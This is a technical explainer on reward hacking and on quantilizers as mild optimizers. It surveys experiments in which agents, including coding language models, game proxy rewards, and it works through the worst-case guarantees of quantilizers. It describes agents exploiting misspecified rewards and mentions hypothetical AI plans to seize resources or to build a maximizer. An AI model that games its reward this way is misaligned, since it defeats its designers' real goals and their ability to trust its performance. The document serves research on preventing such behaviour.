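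The situation is better when the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that there is then a non-trivial unhackable proxy that doesn't simply rank the policies as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this proof works only if the policies' visit counts don't all lie on a single line. It also derived the main theorem from a more general theory, which gives the theorem some independent support.

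As a practical warning, the theorem is weaker than it sounds. It counts a pair as hackable however small the loss of true reward, and however unlikely the agent is to learn either policy. For example, Skalse and colleagues remark that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They concede that their definition is "arguably too strict", and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking. They suggest restricting the available policies, limiting the optimization, or using methods that don't maximize a reward, and they mention imitation learning and quantilizers as possible alternatives.

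### Does a more capable agent game its reward more?

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, provided early experimental evidence on how often gaming happens. They trained agents on nine proxy rewards they wrote for four simulated tasks: controlling cars on a highway, setting social-distancing rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave the wrong weight to a relevant factor, some replaced one measure with another, and one measured the right thing in too small an area.

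Pan and colleagues' main experiment varied the size of the agent's neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. Larger networks had a lower true reward with five of the nine proxies, and for four of them the drop was abrupt. They call such a drop a phase transition, because the agent switches to a qualitatively different policy.

In one traffic task, the agent controls cars that are trying to join a highway. The true reward favours short journeys, but the proxy is the average speed of all cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger ones learned to stop on the ramp and never merge. Stopping can give a higher proxy reward. If 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second while one is stationary on the ramp, the average speed is about 28.6. If that car merges and everyone slows to 27, the average is lower, even though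 the car's passengers now get to their destination.

More capable agents didn't always do worse. In a version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. For most agents, behavior that raised the proxy reward also raised the true reward, but some instead found a bug that kept the plane stationary at the start of the level.

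Pan and colleagues also tested three other kinds of capability, each in one task. In Riverraid, where the proxy penalized jerky movement too lightly, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Finer control of the cars lowered the true reward but left the proxy roughly constant. More virus testing, which gave the pandemic agent better information, lowered the true reward slightly and had no clear effect on the proxy. The evidence that the proxy rises while the true reward falls therefore comes mainly from the experiments on network size.

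The count of five out of nine should also be interpreted with some care. It includes the insulin task, where Pan and colleagues define the true reward as the patient's expected costs. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, a trade-off that a patient who puts health before money might well prefer. The count also leaves out the Riverraid proxy that did harm with longer training, evidently because the count covers only the effects of network size.

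A positive correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward did not prevent gaming. Pan and colleagues found one in most of their tasks, including some where the agent gamed the proxy. The correlation is measured on the episodes an agent currently produces, so it can be high even when another policy would get a high proxy reward and a low true reward.

#### Later evidence on capability and warning signs

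Newer studies have mostly used language models, and they complicate the link between capability and gaming. *SpecBench* (2026) compares how well coding agents do on visible tests with how well they meet the full specification those tests are supposed to check. Stronger models had smaller gaps, although every model had one. The earlier result still stands, because the coding agents could read a description of what the designer wanted. A larger network in the traffic task had no such description, so its extra capacity could only help it find a higher proxy reward.

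Comparisons between existing models also mix the effects of capability and training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review, draws no general conclusion about scale from them. It cites a benchmark on which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited its tasks 0.6 percent of the time, compared with 13.9 percent for a version with further reinforcement learning. This suggests that training on rewards has an effect of its own, but it is a single comparison within one family of models.

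In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) studied 15 environments and five learning algorithms. They report that gaming depends on how often the agent receives rewards and how well those rewards match the true objective. Experts labelled only 2,156 of the 15,247 episodes, and the study's own detectors labelled the rest. One detector tests whether the correlation between proxy and true reward is weakening, so the detection method itself partly produces the link between poorly matched rewards and detected gaming.

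Pan and colleagues also warned that phase transitions come with little warning. They tried several detectors that compare an agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent, and each performed close to chance on at least one task. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) gives more reason to expect warning signs, at least in language models that learn to code. Before sustained gaming appeared, the models became better at judging their own answers, then at predicting what the proxy would reward, and then at reasoning about exploits. Training with a correct reward suppressed the gaming, but the gaming returned rapidly when the models were trained on the proxy again.

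### Can maximizing a proxy be worse than not training at all?

In these experiments, gaming means that the agent does worse than it could have done. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when it would also do worse than an untrained agent whose policy was chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the true reward. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by a randomly initialized network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but fairly harmless. An extremely capable robot that maximized a randomly chosen reward might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable.

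Marklund and colleagues count an outcome as catastrophic if its true value falls below a threshold V†, which lies between the values of these two cases. They prove that a perfect maximizer of the proxy can stay above the threshold only if the proxy carries enough information about the true reward. The required number of bits is at least

(1/a) × KL(V†, v).

Here v is slightly above the value of maximizing an arbitrary reward, and KL is a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are. The attainability, a, is the highest average chance a capable agent has of causing any one outcome. If a is small, the proxy has to identify a great many good outcomes, because the agent can't reach most of them.

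With V† = 0.5 and v = 0.001, for example, the second factor is about 4 bits. If a is one in a million, the proxy must carry at least 4 million bits, or about half a megabyte. That would be manageable, so the argument for catastrophe depends on much more extreme numbers. Marklund and colleagues informally guess that, for an agent managing a company's software, specifying even one outcome might take terabytes, and that the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

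The theorem makes strong assumptions. The agent knows the environment and maximizes the proxy perfectly. The true reward of each outcome is statistically independent of the reward of every other outcome and of what the agent can attain. A second version allows groups of outcomes to share a reward, but the groups must still be independent of each other. Human preferences have far more structure than this, so a proxy could convey a lot about them in a few bits.

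The assumptions fit small test environments badly. In Mountain Car-RR, the true reward is −1 per time step, which a designer can write in one line. Arriving at step 120 is worth almost the same as arriving at step 121, so the rewards of different outcomes are not independent. The designer also put the flag where the car can reach it. A skilled driver can choose to arrive at almost any of the later steps, so the attainability is close to 1, and the bound would be only a few bits even if it applied.

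These environments also leave little room for catastrophe. In Mountain Car-RR, an agent that hovers does no worse than one that never leaves the valley, and the true reward in Osei's cleaning grid can't fall below zero. Video Pinball-RR is an exception, because with a large enough penalty, an agent that traps the ball could score worse than random play. Gaming in these environments therefore neither confirms nor refutes the theorem, since a badly chosen proxy is enough to explain the gaming.

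Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, later replaced the uninformed policy with the value attained when nobody deploys an agent. On this definition, a catastrophe undoes existing benefits, such as those people have built up through past work. Mountain Car has no such benefits for a bad driver to undo.

The earlier paper also proves a more hopeful result, which it calls Goldilocks' Law. Instead of a perfect maximizer, it considers an agent that chooses a probability distribution over policies, P, to maximize

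λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL(P, P₀),

where P₀ spreads its probability evenly over the best uninformed policies. The second term penalizes departures from P₀, and a larger λ means stronger optimization. However few bits the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some value of λ for which this agent has a higher expected true reward than an uninformed policy. The only further condition, apart from finite sets of policies and outcomes, is that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they actually turn out.

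Unlike the bound on information, this result doesn't require independent rewards, but it only establishes that a suitable proxy and λ exist. It doesn't show how to find them or guarantee that a proxy already in use would work at any strength. The starting distribution is also poor because it contains no knowledge of the task, whereas a quantilizer can start from human demonstrations.

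## What is a quantilizer, and how is one made from demonstrations?

A quantilizer chooses at random from the best-scoring fraction q of what its demonstrators do, so it never does anything more than 1/q times as often as they do. Instead of a fixed limit, the agent in Goldilocks' Law has a penalty that grows as it moves away from its starting distribution.

### The exact definition

A quantilizer needs a base distribution D, a proxy reward U and a fraction q that is greater than 0 and at most 1. Carey's definition amounts to the following procedure.

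1. List the actions in order of proxy reward, highest first.
2. Go down the list, adding up the base probabilities, until the total reaches q. The action at which this happens is the threshold action.
3. Give each action above the threshold action a probability of D(a)/q.
4. Give the threshold action whatever probability is left, so that the total is 1.
5. Give every action further down a probability of 0.

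In tasks with many steps, such as Mountain Car, each "action" on the list is a whole policy.

The fraction q is a share of probability, not of the number of actions, so a 0.1-quantilizer might keep a single common action or thousands of rare ones. It chooses among the actions it keeps in proportion to how often the demonstrators take them.

With q = 1, the procedure gives plain imitation. As q approaches 0, only the demonstrators' highest-scoring action remains. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post about Taylor's proposal, describes a 0-quantilizer as a utility maximizer, but this is true only if the base distribution gives every action some probability.

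The procedure limits the density ratio to at most 1/q. The ratio is exactly 1/q for actions ranked above the threshold action and 0 for actions ranked below it. If the actions above the threshold action have a combined base probability of s, the threshold action has a base probability of at least q − s, because adding it brings the total to at least q. The quantilizer gives it a probability of 1 − s/q = (q − s)/q, which is at most its base probability divided by q, so its ratio is also at most 1/q.

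When several actions tie at the threshold, the definition doesn't specify how to divide the remaining probability among them. Carey allows any order, while *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides it in proportion to the base distribution. Both versions stay within the limit and earn the same proxy reward, but their true rewards can differ. In Osei's cleaning grid, for example, covering dirt and delivering it raise the sensor reading equally, so an arbitrary order could select covering over delivering.

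### A worked example

Suppose that demonstrators behave in four ways, one of which is an exploit.

| Behaviour | Base probability | Proxy reward U | True reward U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 0.50 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary | 0.40 | 4 | 4 |
| Skilled | 0.09 | 6 | 6 |
| Exploit | 0.01 | 10 | −20 |

A 0.5-quantilizer keeps the exploit, the skilled behaviour and the ordinary behaviour, which together make up exactly half of the base distribution. Dividing by 0.5 doubles their probabilities to 0.02, 0.18 and 0.80. A 0.1-quantilizer keeps only the exploit and the skilled behaviour and multiplies their probabilities by ten. A 0.01-quantilizer keeps only the exploit. The expected true rewards are:

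- q = 1: 0.50 × 2 + 0.40 × 4 + 0.09 × 6 + 0.01 × (−20) = 2.94
- q = 0.5: 0.80 × 4 + 0.18 × 6 + 0.02 × (−20) = 3.88
- q = 0.1: 0.90 × 6 + 0.10 × (−20) = 3.40
- q = 0.01: 1 × (−20) = −20

With q = 0.25, the quantilizer includes only part of the ordinary behaviour's probability. The exploit gets 0.04 and the skilled behaviour gets 0.36, so the ordinary behaviour gets the remaining 0.60 instead of the 1.60 that dividing by q would give. The expected true reward is 3.76.

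Lowering q raises the expected true reward as long as the behaviour removed is worse than the average of what remains. Lowering q from 1 to 0.5 removes clumsy behaviour worth 2, which raises the average to 3.88. Because the exploit keeps this average slightly below 4, lowering q further removes ordinary behaviour worth 4 and reduces the average. Below a q of about 0.085, the quantilizer does worse than plain imitation, and below about 0.043 its expected true reward is negative.

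An intermediate q is best in the example because a common behaviour scores well above the worst one. Carey's forum post *When to use quantilization* describes this condition as a "sweet-spot" of fairly common actions that substantially outperform imitation. If all four behaviours had the same proxy reward, ranking them would achieve nothing, and imitation would be the safer choice. If the exploit were harmless and really worth 10, the smallest q would be best.

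A designer who sees only the proxy can't find the best q this way. The expected proxy reward is 3.24 at q = 1, 4.48 at 0.5, 6.40 at 0.1 and 10 at 0.01, so each reduction looks like an improvement. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises this concern about quantilizers in general, comparing q to a knob that seems to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly suddenly.

### Why Taylor wanted an agent that doesn't maximize

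Taylor wanted an agent that would pick good but ordinary options. MIRI's summary of her paper describes quantilization as a formal version of satisficing, which means choosing something good enough instead of the best. In one of its examples, an AI system tasked with curing cancer could reduce cancer rates by increasing the rate of some other terminal illness, and this plan might score highly under a badly written objective. If the plan is rare in the base distribution, a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it. The same reasoning applies to plans to seize control of resources, which might help with almost any objective.

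This approach doesn't require anyone to inspect the individual options. *Embedded Agency* compares it to picking from a heap of apples in which one is rotten. If there are 1,000 apples, a random pick is rotten one time in 1,000, and a random pick from the top tenth by some measure is rotten at most one time in 100. Someone who always takes the softest apple may get the rotten one every time.

A simpler satisficer would accept any plan whose expected score exceeds some threshold, including extreme ones. *Mild optimization*, a topic page on agents that don't optimize too hard, gives the example of a system that should paint one car pink and accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95, where success counts as 1. A plan with a 0.99999999 probability of success qualifies, however drastic it is. A plan in which the system rewrites itself as a maximizer or builds one may also qualify,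 since a maximizer would be very likely to get the car painted.

Taylor replied, according to MIRI, that maximizing may be a good way to satisfice but isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. Satisficing requires only a score above a threshold, but a quantilizer must score highly and also match a distribution over actions, which limits how often it can choose a rare plan. For example, if one in a million of the plans in the base distribution involves building a maximizer, a 0.01-quantilizer would choose such a plan at most once in 10,000 decisions on average, however well it scored.

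The reply depends on delegation to a maximizer being rare in the base distribution, and MIRI claims only that quantilization can "potentially" avoid the objection. If the demonstrators often hand their problems to powerful optimizing software, a quantilizer may do so even more often. The same limit restricts useful behaviour. If only one human plan in a million would cure a disease, a 0.01-quantilizer would find a cure at most once in 10,000 attempts. *Mild optimization* makes a similar criticism, that a quantilizer might fail to reach good long-run outcomes if they are very improbable to begin with.

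All of this assumes a base distribution that people can trust, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where one would come from. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests training a model on human behaviour and asking it what a good person would do, but notes that the model might instead imitate someone who wrongly believes they are good.

### Ranking, filtering and cloning

Carey turns demonstrations into a quantilizer as follows.

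1. Record many episodes of people doing the task, including the proxy reward.
2. Add up the proxy reward in each episode, or take its average if the proxy is an average, as in Hopper-RR.
3. Rank the episodes by this figure and keep the top fraction q.
4. Train a neural network by behavioural cloning on the episodes that remain.
5. Let the trained network act in the task.

The proxy reward affects only which episodes are chosen for training. The network is not trained to raise it, and the training method is the same as for the imitator. The imitator and the quantilizers therefore differ only in their data, which makes the comparison fairer. For Mountain Car-RR and Hopper-RR, Carey used small networks with two layers of 20 units. For Video Pinball-RR, where the input is an image of the screen, he used the same type of deep convolutional network as in the game's reinforcement learner.

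Other researchers use the same procedure for reasons unrelated to faulty rewards. *Decision Transformer* (2021), which presents a method for learning from recorded episodes, introduces "Percentile Behavior Cloning" as a baseline. It imitates only the top X percent of time steps in the data, ranked by episode return. When data are plentiful, this baseline can match or beat more elaborate methods.

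*Decision Transformer* calls this method unrealistic in practice, because the only way to find the best percentage is to run the resulting agents in the environment. Choosing q is harder still with a faulty proxy, because test runs would show the proxy reward, and the q with the highest proxy reward may be the wrong choice, as the worked example illustrates.

### How the trained agent differs from the ideal quantilizer

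The trained agent learns from a finite sample of runs, and Carey points out that it also reproduces the selected behaviour only approximately.

Sampling error can break the limit of 1/q. Suppose people behave as in the worked example, and a designer records 100 episodes and keeps the top 10. On average, one of the 100 contains the exploit, so it would make up a tenth of the training data, as the theory predicts. But there is about an 8 percent chance that three or more contain it. In that case, the exploit makes up at least 30 percent of the selected episodes, at least 30 times its true frequency, and an agent that copied them perfectly would have an expected true reward of at most −1.8. Sampling error can also help, since there is a 37 percent chance that none of the 100 episodes contains the exploit.

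Luck within an episode causes a different problem, because the ideal quantilizer ranks actions by their expected proxy reward, while the recipe ranks episodes by the reward they happened to earn. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, study a related method that trains on all the episodes, labelled with their returns, and then imitates the actions that went with a high return. One of their examples also shows how filtering can fail. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 0.9, a gamble gives 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and the demonstrators choose each half the time. The top 5 percent of episodes are then all winning gambles. An agent that clones them always gambles and earns 0.1 on average, compared with 0.5 for imitating everyone. An ideal 0.05-quantilizer would always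 choose the safe action and earn 0.9.

Every reward in this example is correct, so the loss comes entirely from selecting demonstrations that scored well by luck. The problem is probably smaller in Mountain Car, where only the starting position varies, than in Video Pinball, where even random play can score well.

#### The cost of discarding demonstrations

The network's errors matter more in long episodes. An early mistake can take the agent into situations the demonstrators never met, where it may keep making mistakes because it has nothing to copy. Suppose the agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step, and earns a reward of 1 per step until its first mistake and nothing afterwards. It loses about 2 on average in an episode of 200 steps, but nearly 50 in an episode of 1,000. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) sets out a standard analysis in which the number of demonstrations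 needed for a given accuracy can grow with the square of the episode's length.

Filtering leaves fewer demonstrations to learn from. With q = 0.01, the smallest value for which Carey reports results, about 9 episodes of Mountain Car, 38 of Hopper and 4 of Video Pinball remain. A smaller q selects runs with a higher proxy reward but makes them harder to copy, and the second effect can outweigh the first.

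*Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (2022) provides some evidence from physical robots. In the hardest of its four tasks, cloning all the recorded runs gave an average score of 0.818. Cloning the best 90 or 70 percent gave 0.789, and cloning the best 50 percent, or 304 runs, gave 0.723. In the other three tasks, cloning the best 90 percent also scored slightly below cloning everything. These differences are all small compared with the spread of the scores, so they are weak evidence that filtering did harm, but they don't show that it helped. The experiments also didn't involve a faulty proxy.

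In Hopper-RR, Carey's agent also departs from the ideal in how it chooses actions. The human players used keys that applied a force of −1, 0 or +1 at each of three joints. Carey trained one network per joint to predict these choices, and his agent applied the average predicted force at each joint. If players in some situation pushed a joint one way half the time and the other way half the time, the agent would apply no force, even though no player did so. Averaging may make the movement smoother, but it lets the agent take actions that have zero probability under the base distribution, so the limit on the density ratio doesn't strictly hold.

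### Sampling from an imitator instead

A designer can also keep all the demonstrations, train an ordinary imitator on them, and apply the proxy reward when the agent acts. The imitator proposes many options, a program ranks them by proxy reward, and the agent picks one of the top-ranked options. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a simple version that draws about 1/q options and takes the one with the highest proxy reward.

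This method is only roughly equivalent to a quantilizer. Taking the best of ten options from the four behaviours above selects the exploit 9.6 percent of the time, slightly less than the 10 percent of a 0.1-quantilizer. But it selects the skilled behaviour only 56 percent of the time instead of 90 percent, because often none of the ten options is skilled. Its expected true reward is 2.81, less than the 2.94 from plain imitation. Drawing 1,000 options and choosing at random from the top 100 would come much closer to the quantilizer's 3.40, but would require a hundred times as many draws.

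Even the simple version needs much more computation as q falls. It takes about 100 samples per choice when q is 0.01 and about 10,000 when q is 0.0001. If we measure selection by how many times it halves the range of options, the first is about 6.6 halvings and the second about 13.3, so a hundredfold increase in samples only doubles the selection. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* gives this as a reason to doubt that the method could compete with simply using a larger model. Filtering and cloning avoids the repeated sampling because the selection happens once, before training, and the trained agent needs to generate only one option per choice.

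Sampling also requires a proxy that a program can calculate before the agent acts. This may be easy for a written plan, but in Hopper-RR it would mean simulating an entire run for every candidate. The method uses all the demonstrations, which helps when there are few, but it selects among the imitator's behaviours, including its mistakes. If an imitator sometimes topples forward in Hopper-RR, some of its runs would have a high average lean, and ranking by the proxy could favour those runs.

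## What true reward can each of the three agents guarantee?

The worked example used the true rewards to find the best q, but a real designer wouldn't have them. A designer who knows only the proxy reward and the demonstrations can instead work out how badly each agent could do. Carey shows that this depends on how high or low the implicit reward can go. If it has an upper limit, a quantilizer with a well-chosen q has the best guarantee. If it has only a lower limit, either an agent that maximizes the proxy or an imitator has the best guarantee. If it has no limits, only an exact imitator can guarantee anything.

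### The robust reward problem

Carey calls his framework the robust reward problem. It consists of a set of actions, a known proxy reward U for each action, a class of implicit rewards I that the designer considers possible, and the base distribution D. As before, an action can be a whole policy. The agent chooses a strategy S, which gives each action a probability, and its expected true reward is

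E_S[U + I],

where the subscript means that the average is over actions drawn from S.

A strategy's guarantee is the lowest true reward it could get under any permitted I, as if an opponent saw the strategy and then picked the worst I for it. The best strategy has the highest guarantee. In this framework, the plain reinforcement learner appears as a maximizer, an idealized agent that always takes the action with the highest proxy reward.

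If the opponent could pick any I at all, no strategy would guarantee anything. Carey therefore considers only implicit rewards for which the demonstrations are k-adequate, which means that

E_D[I] ≥ −k.

In words, the demonstrators' average hidden loss is at most k. In the four-behaviour example, the exploit has an implicit reward of −30 and a base probability of 0.01, and the other behaviours have implicit rewards of 0. The average implicit reward is −0.3, so the demonstrations are k-adequate for k = 0.3.

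Carey bases the condition on his assumption that a good teacher demonstrates whatever she leaves out of the reward. Someone who forgets to penalize a cleaning robot for breaking vases probably doesn't break many vases while cleaning.

The condition is weak on its own because any demonstrations with a finite average hidden loss are k-adequate for some k. It only helps if k is small and the designer has some idea of its value. There is no general reason to expect a small k when the demonstrators themselves pursue the proxy. In the comments on *When to use quantilization*, a reader gives the example of teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. The reply concedes that all the teachers might exploit the scores as far as they can, and the theory would then put no limit on the hidden loss.

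The framework also assumes that an action has the same implicit reward whoever takes it. This assumption could fail for a trading program that runs in thousands of copies, because a sale that is harmless when one person makes it may be harmful when all the copies make it at once.

### When hidden merit has a limit

Suppose that no action has an implicit reward above c, so the proxy can understate an action's value by at most c. A q-quantilizer then guarantees a true reward of at least

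E_Q[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q,

where E_Q[U] is its own expected proxy reward. Taylor proved this for c = 0, when the last term disappears, and Carey extended it to other values of c. With c = 0 and q = 0.1, the hidden loss is at most 10k, which is the tenfold limit in MIRI's announcement.

The proof is short. Because I is at most c, the quantity I − c is never positive. The quantilizer takes each action at most 1/q times as often as the demonstrators do, so its average of I − c is at worst 1/q times theirs. Their average is at least −(k + c), and the quantilizer's average implicit reward is therefore at least

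c − (k + c)/q,

which is another way of writing the last two terms of the guarantee. This version makes the cost of quantilizing easier to see. The sum k + c is the furthest that the demonstrators' average implicit reward can fall below the upper limit, and the quantilizer multiplies that shortfall by 1/q.

In the example, c = 0 and k = 0.3, so the 0.5-quantilizer guarantees 4.48 − 0.6 = 3.88, the same true reward it earned earlier. The two match because all the hidden loss is in the exploit, which the quantilizer takes twice as often as the demonstrators do, and the opponent couldn't have lowered the quantilizer's true reward further by placing the loss elsewhere.

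No other strategy has a better guarantee than a quantilizer with the best q. Take any strategy that uses only actions the demonstrators sometimes take, and let t be its highest density ratio. The opponent makes the action with that ratio as bad as k-adequacy allows and gives every other action an implicit reward of c. The strategy's average implicit reward is then c − (k + c)t, the same as the bound for a quantilizer with q = 1/t. That quantilizer gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as a ratio of t permits, so it earns at least as much proxy reward and its guarantee is at least as good.

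A strategy that sometimes takes an action the demonstrators never take has no guarantee on its true reward, because the opponent can make that action as bad as they like without affecting the demonstrators' average. Suppose the example had a fifth behaviour with a base probability of 0, a proxy reward of 12 and a true reward of −100. The imitator and the quantilizers would never choose it, so their results wouldn't change. The maximizer would switch to it from the old exploit, and its true reward would fall from −20 to −100.

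Strictly speaking, even a tiny chance of leaving the demonstrated behaviour removes the guarantee. Carey's trained networks don't meet this standard.

#### Leaving out the very top

Because exploits tend to have the highest proxy rewards, a designer might discard the top 1 percent as well as the bottom 90 percent. In the example, this would leave only the skilled behaviour, whose true reward of 6 is higher than any quantilizer's, but the guarantee would be worse. An agent that always takes the skilled behaviour takes it about 11 times as often as the demonstrators do, so it guarantees only 6 − 0.3/0.09 = 2.67, compared with 3.40 for the 0.1-quantilizer.

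Cutting off the highest-scoring actions makes sense if the designer has evidence that the hidden losses are among them. According to a reply in the forum discussion *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, this is reasonable for tasks such as stacking blocks if most of the risk of disaster comes from rare actions with extreme scores. But it doesn't help with tasks far outside the normal human range, such as curing cancer, for which a 99th-percentile action isn't good enough.

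#### The cost of possible hidden merit

The guarantee gets worse as c rises, because a quantilizer may discard behaviour whose true reward is higher than its observed reward. Suppose the clumsy behaviour, the most common of the four, has a true reward of 12 instead of 2. The imitator's expected true reward rises from 2.94 to 7.94. The 0.5-quantilizer never uses the clumsy behaviour, so its expected true reward stays at 3.88.

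Even the possibility of such merit lowers the quantilizer's guarantee. If the designer knows only that k = 0.3 and that hidden merit could be as high as 10, the 0.5-quantilizer's guarantee falls from 3.88 to −6.12. The opponent can now assign all the merit to the clumsy behaviour and a much larger hidden loss to the behaviours that the quantilizer keeps, because the two average out for the demonstrators. The imitator's guarantee remains 2.94, because the imitator keeps the behaviour with hidden merit as well as those with hidden loss.

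### Choosing q

When the implicit reward has an upper limit, a designer who knows k and c can calculate the best q without knowing the true reward. The designer starts with the highest-scoring behaviour and works down the list. Including the next behaviour improves the guarantee if its proxy reward plus c is higher than the current guarantee, and worsens it otherwise.

With c = 0 and k = 0.3, the exploit alone guarantees −20. Adding the skilled behaviour raises the guarantee to 3.40. The ordinary behaviour has a proxy reward of 4, which is above 3.40, so adding it raises the guarantee to 3.88. The clumsy behaviour has a proxy reward of 2, so adding it would lower the guarantee, and the designer stops at q = 0.5. The table gives the guarantees for other values of k, again with c = 0.

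| Hidden loss k | q = 1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.24 | 4.48 | 6.40 | 10.00 |
| 0.05 | 3.19 | 4.38 | 5.90 | 5.00 |
| 0.3 | 2.94 | 3.88 | 3.40 | −20.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.74 | 1.48 | −8.60 | −140.00 |

If the demonstrators have no hidden loss, the designer can safely choose the highest-scoring thing they ever do. As k grows, the best q rises from 0.01 to 0.1, then to 0.5, and finally to 1, which is plain imitation.

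The rule for adding behaviours also implies that plain imitation is best when k + c is at least the difference between the demonstrators' average and lowest proxy rewards. In the example, this difference is 3.24 − 2 = 1.24. With k = 0.3, imitation is therefore best if the possible hidden merit, c, is at least 0.94.

Quantilizing is therefore worthwhile only if the proxy varies a good deal among the demonstrations. It can't vary much in Osei's cleaning grid, where her honest policy raises the sensor reading by 3.9 on average and the reading can't rise by more than 4. The policy delivers 3.6 units of dirt on average, so its average hidden loss is 0.3. If the demonstrators followed this policy, a 0.5-quantilizer could double that loss to 0.6. It could then guarantee at most 4 − 0.6 = 3.4, less than the 3.6 from imitating all the demonstrators.

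Mountain Car-RR also favours imitation by this measure. Suppose the demonstrators on average match the driver who reaches the flag at step 120, with a proxy reward of −48 and an implicit reward of −72. The implicit reward can't exceed 40, so k + c = 112. A q below 1 could give a better guarantee only if the worst demonstrator had a proxy reward below −160, but a driver who idles in the valley for the whole episode gets about −100.

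In Hopper-RR, the guarantee also depends on the units used for the lean. The lean is so small compared with the true reward that no gain in proxy reward could make up for the shortfall k + c. If the designer multiplied the lean by a large number, the quantilizer would select the same runs, but the implicit reward and the guarantee would change. A poor guarantee in one set of units is therefore not strong evidence that the quantilizer will do badly.

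In practice, designers don't know k. They could ask an expert to judge the true reward of a sample of demonstrations, but rare exploits are easy to miss. In the example, a random sample of 50 would contain no exploit about 60 percent of the time. In that case the expert would estimate k as 0, and designers using the table would choose the smallest q, which has a true reward of −20.

### When hidden losses have a limit

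Now suppose that the implicit reward can be arbitrarily high but never falls below −c, so that c is the largest possible hidden loss. This might be true of a program that suggests edits to a writer, since a bad suggestion wastes a few seconds, while a good one could be worth more than any score reflects.

Two guarantees follow immediately. The maximizer gets at least

max U − c,

because its hidden loss can't exceed c. The imitator gets at least

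E_D[U] − k,

by the definition of k-adequacy. The better of the two depends on c. If no behaviour in the example could have a hidden loss above 5, the maximizer would guarantee 10 − 5 = 5, compared with the imitator's 2.94. If c were 30, the maximizer would guarantee only −20. The guarantees are equal when c is 7.06.

A limit on hidden losses doesn't help the maximizer if the limit is as large as the proxy reward it can gain. In Osei's grid, the sensor reading can rise by at most 4 and the hidden loss is also at most 4, so the maximizer can guarantee only a true reward of 0. The agent she trained on the sensor reading received a true reward of 0.

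Quantilizers do poorly in this case. When c = 5, the 0.5-quantilizer guarantees only 4.48 − 5 = −0.52, less than either the maximizer or the imitator. The opponent can assign a hidden loss of 5 to everything the quantilizer does and offset it by assigning merit to the clumsy behaviour that the quantilizer discards. So the quantilizer has the same worst-case hidden loss as the maximizer but a lower proxy reward.

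#### A correction to the published theorem

Carey's Theorem 8 is meant to prove that no strategy can improve on these two guarantees. He states that for every strategy, the opponent can find an implicit reward that keeps the true reward at or below both E_D[U] − k and max U − c. This can't be right, because it contradicts the maximizer's guarantee. With c = 5 in the example, the opponent could limit the maximizer to 2.94, but the maximizer always gets at least 5.

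His proof works until the last step. Assume for now that k is at most c. For each action that the demonstrators take, compare its probability under the strategy with its probability under D, and let λ be the smallest of these ratios. The strategy is then equivalent to imitating the demonstrators with probability λ and otherwise following some second strategy, which never takes the actions with the smallest ratio. The opponent gives those actions whatever implicit reward makes the demonstrators' average exactly −k, and gives every other action −c. The expected true reward is then at most

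λ(E_D[U] − k) + (1 − λ)(max U − c).

This is a weighted average of the two guarantees. Carey concludes that it can't exceed either of them, but a weighted average is normally above the smaller one. It can't exceed the larger one, and this weaker result is enough for the theorem.

The construction requires k to be at most c, because otherwise the opponent would need an implicit reward below −c. If k is greater than c, the demonstrations add no information, since every strategy's hidden loss is already below k. The opponent can then give every action an implicit reward of −c, and the maximizer has the best guarantee. In either case, the best possible guarantee is the larger of max U − c and E_D[U] − k, so Carey's practical conclusion still holds after the correction.

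### When neither has a limit

If the implicit reward can be arbitrarily high or low, an exact imitator still guarantees E_D[U] − k, and no other strategy guarantees anything. A strategy that differs from D must take some action more often than the demonstrators do and another less often. The opponent can give the first action a hidden loss and the second a hidden gain, in amounts that cancel out for the demonstrators but leave the strategy with a net loss. The opponent can make that net loss as large as they like by increasing both amounts.

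For the 0.5-quantilizer in the example, the opponent could give the clumsy behaviour an implicit reward of m and the ordinary behaviour −1.25m. The demonstrators' average implicit reward is then 0.50m − 0.40 × 1.25m = 0. The quantilizer never takes the clumsy behaviour and takes the ordinary one 80 percent of the time, so its average is −0.80 × 1.25m = −m, however large m is.

This result also applies to a slightly inaccurate imitator. If it uses the clumsy behaviour 49.9 percent of the time instead of 50 and makes up the difference with ordinary behaviour, the opponent can still choose an m large enough to ruin it. An agent that learns from a finite number of recordings will never match D exactly, so in this case the theory gives a trained imitator no absolute advantage over a trained quantilizer. However, a more accurate imitator needs a larger m before it loses a given amount.

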